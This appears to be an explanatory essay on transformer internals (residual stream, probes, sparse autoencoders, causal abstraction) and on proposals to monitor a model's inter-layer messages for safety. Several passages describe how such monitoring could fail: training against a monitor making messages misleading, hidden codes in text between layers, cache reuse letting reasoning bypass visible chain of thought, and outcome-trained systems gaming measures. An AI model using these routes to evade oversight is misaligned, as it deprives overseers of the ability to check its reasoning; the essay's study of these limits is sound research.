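# How Intermediate Variables Pass Between the Layers of a Language Model, and Whether They Can Be Monitored

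## How the layers of a transformer pass information to one another

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. To write, it picks a piece, adds it to the text and runs again. It has dozens of layers that run in a fixed order (GPT-3 has 96). Whatever an early layer computes, such as the name of a country or the first half of a sum, reaches the later layers only as numbers in a vector. Those numbers matter to anyone who wants to know how a model arrived at an answer, and to researchers who propose to monitor models by recording them.

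### From text to prediction

The model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000 entries or more. An embedding matrix then turns each token into a vector, a list of $d$ numbers, where $d$ ranges from a few hundred in small models to tens of thousands in some large ones. The model keeps one vector for each token position, and every layer updates all of them.

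A layer consists of several attention heads, which move information between positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately. "Component" below means an attention head, an MLP or a single neuron of an MLP.

An attention head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, and so obtains a query, a key and a value, all much shorter than $d$ (64 or 128 numbers is common). To update position $i$, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position up to and including $i$: it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights $a_{ij}$ that sum to one. The head averages the values with those weights, and an output matrix $W_O$ expands the average back to length $d$:

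$$\text{head}(x)_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,W_OW_V\,x_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

The four matrices appear only in pairs. The query-key matrix $W_{QK}=W_Q^\top W_K$ determines which tokens the head attends to, and the output-value matrix $W_{OV}=W_OW_V$ determines what it copies from them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a very small model, whose vocabulary has a single token for "Ralph" after a space but splits the name into "R" and "alph" without one. At the token "R", some heads attend to an earlier single-token "Ralph" (the query-key part) and raise the probability that "alph" comes next (the output-value part). Because the two matrices act separately, what a head copies from a token does not depend on which token it is attending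 from, and this can cause errors. If a single head in a one-layer model raises the probability of both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep in bay".

The MLP computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1x+b_1)+b_2$, where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of $W_1$ and the matching column of $W_2$ form one neuron, and an MLP typically has about four times as many neurons as $x$ has entries. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a neuron as a key and a value in a memory. The row is the key, which detects a pattern, and the column is the value, which the neuron adds to the output in proportion to how strongly it responds to the pattern.

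After the last layer, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the final vector into one score per vocabulary entry, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

### The residual stream

No component overwrites the vector at a position. Each one computes its output and adds it. If $h_0$ is the embedding and $h_\ell$ the vector after layer $\ell$, then

$$h_\ell=h_0+\sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\Big(\text{Attn}_k(h_{k-1})+\text{MLP}_k(h'_k)\Big)$$

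where $\text{Attn}_k$ is the summed output of the heads in layer $k$, and $h'_k$ is the vector once those heads have added theirs. This is the form in which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it. The running vector is the residual stream.

Elhage and colleagues proposed thinking of the residual stream as a communication channel that all layers use and that does no processing of its own. A component "reads" by multiplying the stream by its input matrix and "writes" by adding its output to the stream. They developed the idea on toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs. The stream is still a sum of the embedding and the layers' outputs in larger models, because this follows from the architecture rather than from experiments.

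Components that aren't directly connected can still affect each other. Take a neuron in layer 30 with input weights $w$, whose input is $w\cdot h$. Since $h$ is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs, $w\cdot h$ is a sum with one term for each of them. If a component in layer 3 writes through an output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$, the product $w\,W_{\text{out}}$ gives the strength of the link between the two, as if they were directly connected. Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights, and for two heads researchers summarize them as a single number, a composition score. The product covers only the direct route. The layer-3 component can also affect the neuron indirectly, through a head or MLP in between that reads its output and writes something new, possibly at another token position.

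The final logits split up in the same way, because they are $W_U$ times a sum. Each component adds its own term to the score of every possible next token.

### An example with four numbers

Suppose the stream has four entries and the embedding is $(0,0,1,2)$. Component A, in an early layer, computes the value 2 and writes it along the direction $(0.6,\,0.8,\,0,\,0)$, which has length 1. It therefore adds $(1.2,\,1.6,\,0,\,0)$, and the stream becomes $(1.2,\,1.6,\,1,\,2)$.

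Component B, some layers later, reads along A's direction. Its dot product with the stream is $0.6\times1.2+0.8\times1.6=2$, so B recovers A's result exactly. Component C reads along $(0.8,\,-0.6,\,0,\,0)$ and gets $0.8\times1.2-0.6\times1.6=0$. Although B and C read the same two entries of the same vector, only B receives A's result. The virtual weights, which one can compute without running the model, are 1 from A to B and 0 from A to C.

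Now suppose a component D between A and B adds $(0,0,3,2)$. The stream is then $(1.2,\,1.6,\,4,\,4)$, and B still reads 2. What A wrote stays in the stream until another component removes it by reading 2 along A's direction and writing $-2$ along the same direction. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in trained models, where some neurons have output weights that point nearly opposite to their input weights. They suspect that these neurons free up space in the stream.

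From here on, "communication channel" means, in the narrow sense, the set of directions that one component writes to and a later one reads from. In the example, the channel is a single line in a four-dimensional space. For a real attention head, it has up to 64 or 128 dimensions in a space of thousands.

### Layer normalisation

The model also normalises the stream before each component reads it. LayerNorm, the original version, subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. RMSNorm, the version in Llama 2, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. One can fold every step except the division into the neighbouring matrices. The division has to stay separate because the divisor depends on the whole vector.

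In the example, D's write raised the root mean square of the stream from 1.5 to 3. With RMSNorm, B therefore reads $2/3\approx0.67$ instead of $2/1.5\approx1.33$. D halved what B reads even though it wrote nothing along B's direction. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that, for this reason, every component affects almost every later one, if only through the scale. The effect builds up with depth. In modern models the stream grows from layer to layer, and *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that any single layer's share of it shrinks accordingly.

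Researchers usually treat the normalisation scale as a constant, and Baroni and colleagues measured the resulting error. For each attention head in GPT-2 Small, they calculated its direct effect on the logit of the correct next token twice, once with the scale held fixed and once by removing the head's output from the stream and normalising again. The two figures differed, on average, by 49% of the size of the true effect. They then removed normalisation from the GPT-2 models one layer at a time, replacing the standard deviation with a fixed average and retraining briefly after each removal. The difference fell to zero, and the models' prediction loss rose by only 0.03 to 0.10. In an ordinary model, then, adding up contributions under a fixed scale gives the right directions, but getting the amounts right requires recomputing the scale.

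### Models that change the sum

Some recent models do not use the plain sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model family, describes a stream of several parallel vectors, the rows of a matrix $X_l$, with the update

$$X_{l+1}=B_lX_l+C_l\,F_l(A_lX_l)$$

Here $A_l$ combines the parallel vectors into one input for the layer $F_l$, $C_l$ distributes the layer's output among them, and $B_l$ mixes them with each other. The entries of $B_l$ are non-negative and each of its rows and columns sums to one, which keeps signals from growing out of control over many layers. In *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) report that frontier models increasingly adopt designs of this type, and that this constrained mixing contributes little. Models with 15 billion parameters averaged 55.4 on five benchmarks without it, 55.0 with it, and 52.4 with an ordinary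 single stream. Without mixing, each layer again just adds its output to what is already there, but to several vectors instead of one. Interpretability tools seem to carry over in part, since *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) adapts several of them to parallel streams.

The developers of the Kimi models went further with a second change, attention residuals, which store the outputs of earlier layers separately and give each later layer a learned weighted mixture of them. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) explains that in a plain sum, the output of layer 3 is still present when layer 30 runs, but layer 30 cannot pick it out. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes a variant that needs fewer computing resources because it combines neighbouring outputs into block summaries.

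If a model uses parallel streams, a record of everything that crosses a given point is a few times wider than with a single stream. With attention residuals, later layers can read directly from before that point, so the record has to include every earlier output or summary that they can still use.

### Features, superposition, autoencoders and probes

The individual entries of the residual stream have no particular meaning. If we rotated the whole space and adjusted every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. Researchers therefore look for meaning in directions. An activation is the vector a model produces at a given layer and position for a given input, and a feature is a direction in the space of activations that represents some property of the input or of the computation. The dot product of the activation with that direction measures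 how strongly the feature is present.

Barez and colleagues describe a well-known example, in which researchers found a direction in the residual stream that steers a model towards or away from refusing a request. They add that this may be only one of several ways the model represents refusal. Models represent many concepts as directions, but some concepts take up curved or many-dimensional shapes instead.

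The stream has few dimensions for all these directions. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by 100 to one, and as many again have yet to read from it. Superposition is the hypothesis that models store more features than the vector has dimensions by using directions that are nearly orthogonal (at right angles). A stream with four dimensions has room for four directions that do not interfere with each other. With five, even the best arrangement leaves some pair overlapping by a quarter, so a value of 2 on one feature can show up as 0.5 or -0.5 on another. With thousands of dimensions, the overlaps can be far smaller, and a model can fit in a great many extra features with little noise. Superposition would explain why single neurons so often respond to several unrelated things, but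 such neurons do not prove it, since they can also arise when there is enough space for every feature.

If features overlap like this, someone has to untangle them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rebuilds an activation $h$ from a few entries of a large learned dictionary of directions. An encoder $E$ turns $h$ into a long list of strengths $z=E(h)$, a decoder $D$ adds up the corresponding directions, and training minimises

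$$\|h-D(z)\|^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$$

The first term rewards an accurate copy, and the second, the sum of the absolute strengths, pushes most of the strengths to zero. For a stream of width 4,096, a dictionary eight times as large has 32,768 features, of which only a small fraction are active on any one token. At the word "bank" in a sentence about a mortgage, one of the active features might be a feature for financial institutions. The SAE does not label its features, so a person or another model has to look at the texts on which a feature is most active and guess what they have in common. Barez and colleagues warn that many of the features SAEs find may play no causal role in the model.

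A probe tests for a property that someone has named in advance. To test whether layer 5 represents parts of speech, for example, a researcher runs the model on text with grammatical labels, saves the layer-5 activations, and trains a simple classifier to predict "noun" or "verb" from them. If the classifier does well on new sentences, the activations contain information about parts of speech. A probe alone cannot show whether any later layer uses that information.

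Anyone with access to a model's weights can record the residual stream at every layer and position. It is much harder to tell what information the layers are passing on in those numbers, and whether people can read it.

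## Splitting a model into smaller black boxes: the idea and its premises

People often call a language model a black box because they can see what goes in and what comes out but can't follow what happens in between. With a recording of the residual stream, one could treat the model as a chain of smaller black boxes. A monitor, human or automated, would read what each box passes to the next and raise an alarm if the content looked dangerous, and nobody would need to understand the inside of any box. In what follows, a boundary is a place between two successive parts of a model where one could record everything the first passes to the second, and a message is what passes across it.

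The idea grew out of several proposals by AI safety researchers, and the early ones asked for a good deal more than monitoring.

### Pieces small enough to audit

Helm-Burger (2021), in *Neural net / decision tree hybrids*, began with a thought experiment. A company trains an enormous network, deletes the neurons it doesn't need, and ends up with a valuable model of about $3\times10^{14}$ parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Its owners have every incentive to use it whether or not they understand it. How much of it could people check? Researchers had by then understood one group of neurons in an image classifier well enough to rebuild it by hand, roughly 50,000 parameters in all. Helm-Burger guessed that a couple more years of progress would raise the limit to $5\times10^5$. Cutting the model into pieces of that size gives

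$$\frac{3\times10^{14}}{5\times10^{5}}=6\times10^{8}\ \text{pieces.}$$

One person auditing one piece per working day would need more than two million years to audit 600 million pieces. Helm-Burger therefore wanted to shrink the model as well as divide it. A model with $5\times10^5$ modules of $5\times10^5$ parameters each would have about $3\times10^{11}$ parameters, so the original model would first have to become a thousand times simpler. Helm-Burger thought this plausible but had not demonstrated it. At that rate, the audit would still take one person about 2,000 years, but a large team could consider attempting it.

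To simplify the model, its designers would replace the single stack of layers with a tree, or a network of branches without loops. Each branch would handle only some of the data and could therefore be smaller. The designers would also restrict what the modules pass to each other, so that people could check the communications as well as the modules. To test whether they had understood a module, auditors would write a replacement by hand, swap it in, and see whether the network regained its performance after some more training. Helm-Burger expected these changes to reduce performance somewhat, but hoped the loss would be small because simple concepts, which people can also grasp, are enough to describe the world effectively.

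Monitoring a model through its messages keeps only the second half of this plan. The modules can stay opaque as long as people can read what passes between them.

### Layers that communicate only in language

In a 2022 comment, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, suggested forcing some of a model's activations to be natural language, so that certain layers could pass information to the next layer only as text. Human reviewers would check that the text was relevant, meaningful and concise, and trained AI systems would extend these checks to a larger scale. If someone changed the input to a subsystem, its output would have to change in a way that made sense. Weaker models would also paraphrase the text between layers, to make it hard for the system to hide codes in its choice of words.

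Kaplan summed this up as "enforce interpretability at any cost" and expected it to reduce capability greatly, perhaps enormously, though possibly less for very advanced systems. The reduction matters because developers compete. If the most efficient way to predict the world uses concepts that people don't have, a model restricted to human concepts will predict less well, and a developer who skips the restriction will have the better product.

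Kaplan said that a crucial question is how powerful the subsystems should be. The options range from cautious, where each subsystem is at most as capable as a person or well below that, to risky, where a single layer of language divides the whole system in half.

One reply to Kaplan held that what the training optimises matters more. If developers train each part to carry out a process they understand and approve of, and hope that a good process will lead to good outcomes, the power of the parts matters fairly little because the developers understand what each one does. Such a system may be considerably less capable, however. If they instead train the text between the parts for whatever produces good outcomes, each step may still make sense to a reader, but nobody knows why the steps together lead to good results. If the system then misbehaves, training has produced the misbehaviour directly,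 rather than the misbehaviour having emerged from harmless steps. The text may also serve a different purpose from the one a reader would assume.

Versions of the second approach range from fairly safe to unworkably dangerous. The reply recommended starting from a process people understand and carefully adding small opaque pieces. It seemed much riskier to start from a system trained for outcomes, then add paraphrasing and narrower bottlenecks and split it into smaller pieces.

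The distinction predates this exchange. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, an essay on why the research organisation Ought builds process-based systems, mostly credits the researchers Paul Christiano and Jon Uesato. It warns that systems trained on outcomes may game the outcome measure, and that developers will find it hard to move away from such systems once they are established. A counterargument is that human supervision is scarce, and people might do better to use it to specify the desired outcome than to supervise a complicated process. *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* says that a related idea is now also called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), and stresses that the approach isn't meant to be a complete solution to safety.

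Ordinary language models fall on the outcome side. Training adjusts all layers together to improve the final prediction, and no term in the objective rewards the messages between layers for being understandable to people. A monitor that only reads the messages doesn't make this worse. But if developers then trained the model until the monitor stopped raising alarms, they would be optimising the messages for an outcome too, and one way to achieve that outcome is to make the messages misleading.

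### Interfaces that training produces by itself

Both proposals require new kinds of model. Reading the interfaces that training has already produced in an existing model would take fewer resources, but we need a reason to expect that such interfaces exist.

Suppose an early component computes which country a text is about, and several later components use the result. The later components' weights are the same for every input, so each one reads along fixed directions. If the early component wrote "France" along one direction in one sentence and along an unrelated direction in the next, the later components could not use it. Training therefore pushes all these components towards a shared, stable format.

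Some alignment researchers conclude that these formats are the best thing to study in a network. They compare the task to reading programs in an unknown programming language. Working out the language is hard but only has to be done once, whereas programs made by randomly altering machine code would each have to be worked out from scratch. Similarly, someone who has worked out a format can read everything a model expresses in it. Editing a message should also have fewer side effects than editing weights, because the channel exists only to carry information.

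The argument supports a narrower conclusion than this comparison suggests. It gives a reason for one writer and its readers to share a format, but not for the whole model to share one, so a model could contain thousands of private formats. Defenders of the argument can reply that adopting an existing format would be easier for a newly forming component than establishing a new one. Experiments are needed to determine whether a message keeps its form from layer to layer.

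Another way to analyze an existing model is to start from the components that read the residual stream. Each attention head or MLP is an information channel that reads only part of the stream and writes a result. To find that part, one can measure how the component's output responds to small changes in its input, use those measurements to approximate the component by a linear map, and then look for a simpler map that depends on only a few directions. Those directions define the message for that component. Sparse autoencoders, by contrast, do not take into account what any component reads from the stream.

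This method also depends on someone deciding which signals in a component matter, because compressing the component means discarding the others as noise. It isn't obvious that people know which signals matter for safety.

### The five premises

The argument for monitoring a model through its internal messages rests on five premises.

1. **Separability:** The model divides into parts that one can sensibly treat as units.
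2. **Completeness:** Everything that one part receives from another crosses a boundary that the monitor records.
3. **Legibility:** People, or tools they have good reason to trust, can read the messages correctly.
4. **Smallness:** No part can do the dangerous reasoning alone, between one boundary and the next.
5. **Visibility:** If the model as a whole would cause harm, the messages show it.

If the smallness premise holds, any dangerous reasoning has to extend over several parts, so some of its intermediate results must pass between them. Separability and completeness ensure that those results are in the record. Legibility means the monitor can read them, and visibility means they contain something it can recognise.

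Dividing a model into layers doesn't necessarily separate its functions, although having the layers already in place makes separability look like the easiest of the five premises to satisfy. One calculation may span several layers, and one layer contributes to many unrelated calculations at once. A monitor reading the values between layers can therefore see a half-finished result that people have no word for. The record is still complete, but it's harder to interpret.

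### What a complete record contains

Completeness is the one premise that can be proved from the architecture. Consider a single forward pass, meaning one run of the model over a text of $n$ tokens. Write $h_\ell^{(i)}$ for the stream at position $i$ after layer $\ell$. The next layer computes

$$h_{\ell+1}^{(i)}=F_{\ell+1}\big(h_\ell^{(1)},\dots,h_\ell^{(i)}\big),$$

where the function $F_{\ell+1}$ depends only on the fixed weights. So the stream at all positions after layer $\ell$ settles the stream at all positions after layer $\ell+1$, and so on up to the final logits. If two texts produced exactly the same vectors at every position after layer 6, the model would treat them identically from then on. In a transformer without attention residuals, the stream at one layer across all positions is therefore a complete boundary.

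The stream at one position holds only part of the information that passes between layers. In "The capital of France is", suppose that a head in layer 8 copies information about France from the position of "France" to the position of "is". A monitor that recorded only the last position after layer 6 would miss this information, because it would still be at the position of "France". Researchers often study the last position alone because the model makes its prediction there. That can be enough to find a variable, but not to show that a variable was absent from the computation.

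As a model writes an answer, it caches the keys and values from earlier positions so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. Suppose we cut a 12-layer model after layer 6. The upper six layers receive the layer-6 stream and also use their own cached keys and values. The lower six layers receive nothing from the upper six except the token that the model has just chosen. A complete record of what passes between the two halves therefore consists of the layer-6 stream at every position and the text.

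This is also why researchers consider a model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes out before answering, so important. Any reasoning too long for a single pass through the layers has to go through the text.

Some designs remove that restriction. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* analyses models that run the same layers several times for each token. To save memory, such a model may keep only a few cache slots and reuse them. With up to ten passes per token and five slots, the sixth pass overwrites what the first pass stored. The first pass for the next token then reads the sixth pass's result from that slot, so information moves from a late pass to an early one without going through the text. Each token still gets at most ten passes, but a chain of reasoning could run through about six passes at each of a hundred tokens, or about 600 in a row,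 while the visible text was meaningless filler. For such a model, a complete record would have to include the shared cache.

### Why the size of a message says little

GPT-2 Small, an early 12-layer model that researchers still use widely, has 768 numbers in its stream at each position, or 12,288 bits at 16 bits per number. One token from its vocabulary of 50,257 entries takes at most $\log_2 50{,}257\approx15.6$ bits, so the stream at one position has room for nearly 800 times as many bits as the token that the model writes there. These figures measure storage capacity, and the stream can carry far less information than it has room for.

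At the first position in a text, for example, attention has nothing earlier to draw on, so the stream depends on the first token alone. Only 50,257 different vectors can occur at that position after any given layer, and an observer who sees one of them learns at most 15.6 bits about the input. The other 12,000 or so bits of storage are redundant. The same reasoning applies to a whole text. GPT-2 accepts up to 1,024 tokens, which contain at most about 16,000 bits in total, so the complete boundary for a text of that length can't carry more than that about the input, even though it takes up 12.6 million bits.

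In practice, the amount of information that matters is even lower. Real text is predictable, so an average token carries well under 15.6 bits. Later components read only some directions of the stream, and the last few binary digits of each number rarely affect anything.

But counting information about the input can also understate what a message contains. The stream is a function of the input, so in a strict sense the layers add no information. If a prompt contains the number 8,051 and an early layer works out that it equals 83 × 97, the factors were already implicit in the number. It would still be useful for a monitor to detect that the model had computed them. Neither way of counting bits measures which results are in a form that later layers can use, which is what matters here.

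### How small the boxes have to be

A single cut in the middle of GPT-2 Small leaves six layers in each box and gives the monitor one vector per token to read, while cutting between every pair of adjacent layers leaves one layer in each box and gives it 11. More cuts leave less room for unobserved reasoning, but the monitor has more to read and is more likely to make a mistake. A 96-layer model has 95 boundaries between layers. If a tool read each vector correctly 99% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would read all 95 vectors at one token position correctly only 38% of the time.

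Even a single layer is a large box. Each layer of GPT-3 has about 1.8 billion parameters, 3,600 times as many as Helm-Burger's auditable piece. The monitoring proposal can still work if a layer, however large, can take only a few steps of reasoning in sequence.

Researchers have found a way to put a number on such steps. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define the opaque serial depth of a system as the length of the longest computation it can do without passing through an interpretable intermediate step. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, adopt this idea and propose a standard for what counts as interpretable. They represent the model as a circuit whose gates each combine two 32-bit values into one, and then count the gates along the longest path.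 The online version from Redwood Research, the safety organisation where they work, gives a rough formula for a standard transformer:

$$\text{depth}\approx \text{layers}\times\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 n\rceil+17\big)$$

Here $d$ is the width of the stream, $n$ is the number of tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms come from adding numbers in pairs, which halves how many remain after each round, so ten rounds are enough to add 1,024 numbers.

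For GPT-2 Small with a full context, the formula gives $12\times(40+10+17)=804$. The longest opaque stretch would fall to about 402 if a boundary in the middle counted as interpretable, and to 67 if the boundary after every layer did. By the same measure, Redwood Research puts every open-source model that reasons in written text at or below 17,000. A model that feeds its activations back in as its next input, without turning them into text, adds the depth of a whole forward pass at every step, so one the size of GPT-2 Small would exceed 17,000 after about 22 steps.

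Sheffield and colleagues, however, propose a standard by which a boundary inside the model doesn't count as interpretable, so splitting the model there doesn't make the black boxes smaller. They accept only outputs in a medium such as text or code, from a model that first learned to imitate human-made examples of that medium. Later training by trial and error doesn't disqualify the text, even if it makes the text hard to read in practice. The standard does exclude text that developers train through as if it were another layer of adjustable numbers, and text that a system has been strongly optimised to use as an encoding of activations. As in the reply to Kaplan, the worry is that words optimised this way can drift from their ordinary meanings. A language layer in the middle of a model would fail the test if developers trained it that way, even though it consists entirely of words.

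Someone who proposes to monitor the residual stream has to reject this standard or show that tools can make up for the stream's lack of connection to human language. Splitting a computation at a boundary therefore makes its opaque parts smaller only if people can read what crosses the boundary.

Depth is also only a proxy for dangerous reasoning. A shallow box can still be wide, running many calculations in parallel and storing many memorised facts. A layer that had memorised a harmful recipe would need very few steps to produce it.

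### Whether harm shows in the messages

Visibility is the hardest premise to defend. A computer chip satisfies the other four about as well as anything could. It consists of separate logic gates, the wires carry everything that passes between them, each message is a 0 or a 1 that an engineer can measure, and no gate can plan anything. Yet someone who watched every gate could not tell whether the chip was running a word processor or a virus.

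The general objection is that understanding the parts of a system doesn't necessarily mean understanding the whole. An engineer can know exactly how transistors work, how processors combine them, and how to program a neural network from scratch, and still not understand what a trained network is doing. Similarly, a large organisation of well-meaning people can do damage that none of them intended, because nobody in it knows everything the organisation is doing. Members who could foresee the damage could act to prevent it, but the monitoring proposal calls for parts too limited to do that. The smaller the boxes, the less of the harm each could detect, and the more messages a monitor would have to combine to detect it.

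Defenders reply that people routinely combine comprehensible parts into comprehensible wholes. Chip factories have billions of components, and the Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code. They see the task as mostly engineering, and think the main problem is that an equally powerful system that nobody understands may be much easier to build. But these examples are less reassuring than they seem, because people designed those systems and chose the interfaces partly so that other people could work on them, which isn't true of a trained network. Even so, people understand these systems well enough to run them but not well enough to rule out serious faults.

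A better reply is that a system with few parts, clear messages between them and no strange interactions has fewer ways to do something that no message reveals. Some people who hold this view think natural language is a good interface between the parts. Critics point out that language often fails between people, usually because someone can't put what they want into words rather than because two people mean different things by a word like "tree".

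Kaplan also anticipated that the answers to simple questions about a model's overall behaviour might not be located in any one place, and that the whole might behave badly even if every step made sense. Kaplan suggested training more models to work out the overall behaviour from the messages. That could work, but the people in charge would then have to trust these additional models, which would also be black boxes.

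How visible a harm is at the boundaries probably depends on the kind of harm. To deceive a user deliberately, a model has to keep track of what is true and what the user believes, and both variables could show up at a boundary. Other harms don't require such a variable. For example, a model that screens loan applications might disadvantage one group through thousands of slight effects of wording, address and employment history. A monitor could read every message correctly and find nothing objectionable in any single application, because the pattern appears only across many applicants' results.

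## What counts as an intermediate variable

Suppose a probe used to monitor for deception can predict, from the residual stream at layer 20, whether the user holds a false belief. The model may have inferred what the user believes and be acting on it. Or the user's wording may reveal the belief, and the residual stream may still carry information about the wording. The probe could succeed in both cases, so monitoring also requires a test that distinguishes them.

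### Decodable, available, used

A quantity counts as an intermediate variable only if the model uses it. The model uses a quantity on a given task if changing that quantity changes what the model goes on to compute. It is not enough for the quantity to be decodable, meaning that someone can predict its value from an activation, or available to the later layers, meaning that at least one later component already reads along a direction in which the quantity varies.

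A successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the variable the probe recovers. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a thought experiment that adds one neuron to one layer of an ordinary language model. The neuron's value is −1 when the subject of the sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine, so a probe on the neuron would recover the subject's gender perfectly. But the neuron has no outgoing weights, so the enlarged model behaves exactly like the original on every input.

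Ordinary models also represent gender in directions that later components read, because they use it to continue "The woman ran down the street because" with "she". After "The woman next to the counter", the choice between "is" and "are" depends on whether the subject is singular. A competent model wouldn't use gender to make that choice, although a probe would find gender just as easily as in the first sentence.

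Probes can also do some of the computing themselves. If an activation held only the number 8,051, a large enough neural network trained as a probe might learn to output the factors 83 and 97, which the model had never worked out. Researchers therefore prefer linear probes. Every attention head and MLP starts by multiplying the stream by a matrix, so a later component could in principle pick up in one step whatever a linear probe finds. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) calls linear decodability a decent heuristic for whether a later system can easily read the information. But even a linear probe can add, so if the stream holds 3 along one direction and 4 along another, a probe with a weight of 1 on each outputs 7, whether or not the model ever computes the sum.

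Geiger, Harding and Icard also take from the philosophy of representation the requirement that a representation can be wrong. If a network state represents "these two faces have the same expression", then forcing the network into that state when the expressions differ should make it answer as if they matched. To check this, a researcher has to change the activation, not just read it.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

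The theory of causal abstraction specifies which changes to make and what should follow from them. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses it to describe many interpretability methods in the same terms, including sparse autoencoders and steering.

The researcher first writes down an algorithm with named variables. For a network that adds three numbers, one candidate is

$$S=a+b,\qquad Y=S+c.$$

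To intervene on $S$ means to ignore its rule and set its value by hand. With $a=3$, $b=4$ and $c=5$, the algorithm normally gives $Y=12$. If we set $S$ to 12, it gives $Y=17$.

The next step is a mapping from activations to variables. It assigns each variable a separate part of the network's activations and a function that translates the state of that part into a value. Some activations may be left unassigned. The function can discard detail. Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example with two neurons that compute $\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$. For the inputs 5 and 2, the neurons output 3 and 0, and for 2 and 2 they both output 0. The mapping sets a variable named "equal" to 1 if the two outputs agree and to 0 otherwise, ignoring the size of the difference.

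Then comes the test. Intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same answer as making the matching intervention on the algorithm:

$$\tau\big(\text{Run}(N_i)\big)=\text{Run}\big(A_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

Here $N_i$ is the network after intervention $i$, $\omega(i)$ is the matching intervention on the algorithm $A$, and $\tau$ is the mapping from the network's states to the algorithm's variables. If the equation holds for every intervention in the chosen set, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, and researchers say the network implements it.

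### Swapping a + b

Setting activations to arbitrary numbers could put the network in a state that no real input produces. An interchange intervention instead takes the new value from a run on another input. Let the base input be $(3,4,5)$, for which the network answers 12, and the source input $(10,2,6)$, for which it answers 18. We copy the part of the activation thought to hold $a+b$ from the source run into the base run, and let the later layers finish. The result depends on what that part really holds:

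| What the copied part holds | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| $a+b$ | $12+5=17$ |
| $a$ alone | $10+4+5=19$ |
| $b$ alone | $3+2+5=10$ |
| The finished sum $a+b+c$ | 18 |
| Nothing that later layers use | 12 |

One pair of inputs could give the right answer by luck, so researchers run many. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs for which the network's answer after the swap equals the algorithm's:

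$$\text{IIA}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(x,x')\in P}\mathbf{1}\big[N_{x\leftarrow x'}(x)=A_{x\leftarrow x'}(x)\big]$$

$P$ is the set of pairs, $x$ is the base, $x'$ is the source, and the bracket is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. On a yes-or-no task, even a swap that does nothing may score about 50%, so the score needs a baseline. Muratore and Mathis (2026) point out in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that the score depends only on the algorithm's final answer, not on its inner rules. A high score therefore doesn't single out one algorithm, and *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) shows that several can fit the same network.

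It remains to decide which part of the activation to copy. Suppose the stream has two entries, and the network stores $a+b$ along the direction $u=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and $c$ along $v=(-0.8,\,0.6)$. A later component reads along both directions and adds the results. The stream is then

$$7u+5v=(0.2,\,8.6)\ \text{for the base},\qquad 12u+6v=(2.4,\,13.2)\ \text{for the source.}$$

Copying only the first entry gives an answer of 11.56, copying only the second gives 18.44, and copying both gives 18. No choice of entries gives 17, because each entry mixes the two quantities. Copying only what lies along $u$ changes the base stream to $(0.2,\,8.6)+(12-7)(0.6,\,0.8)=(3.2,\,12.6)$, and the answer becomes exactly 17. In general, if $\Pi$ is the matrix that projects onto the chosen subspace, the new activation is

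$$h_{\text{new}}=\Pi\,h_{\text{source}}+(I-\Pi)\,h_{\text{base}}.$$

### Learning where the variable is

In a real model, nobody knows $u$ in advance. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn it. The researcher picks a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions $k$. A rotation matrix $Q$ turns the activation $h$ into new coordinates $z=Qh$. DAS swaps the first $k$ coordinates between two runs, rotates back, and runs the rest of the model. Gradient descent then adjusts $Q$, but not the model's weights, so that the model's answers after the swap match the algorithm's. The researcher computes the final score on pairs that weren't used to train $Q$.

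*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) chooses $k$ by repeating the search with different values and keeping the best result. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes Boundless DAS, a version that learns the number of dimensions along with the rotation, and applies it to the language model Alpaca.

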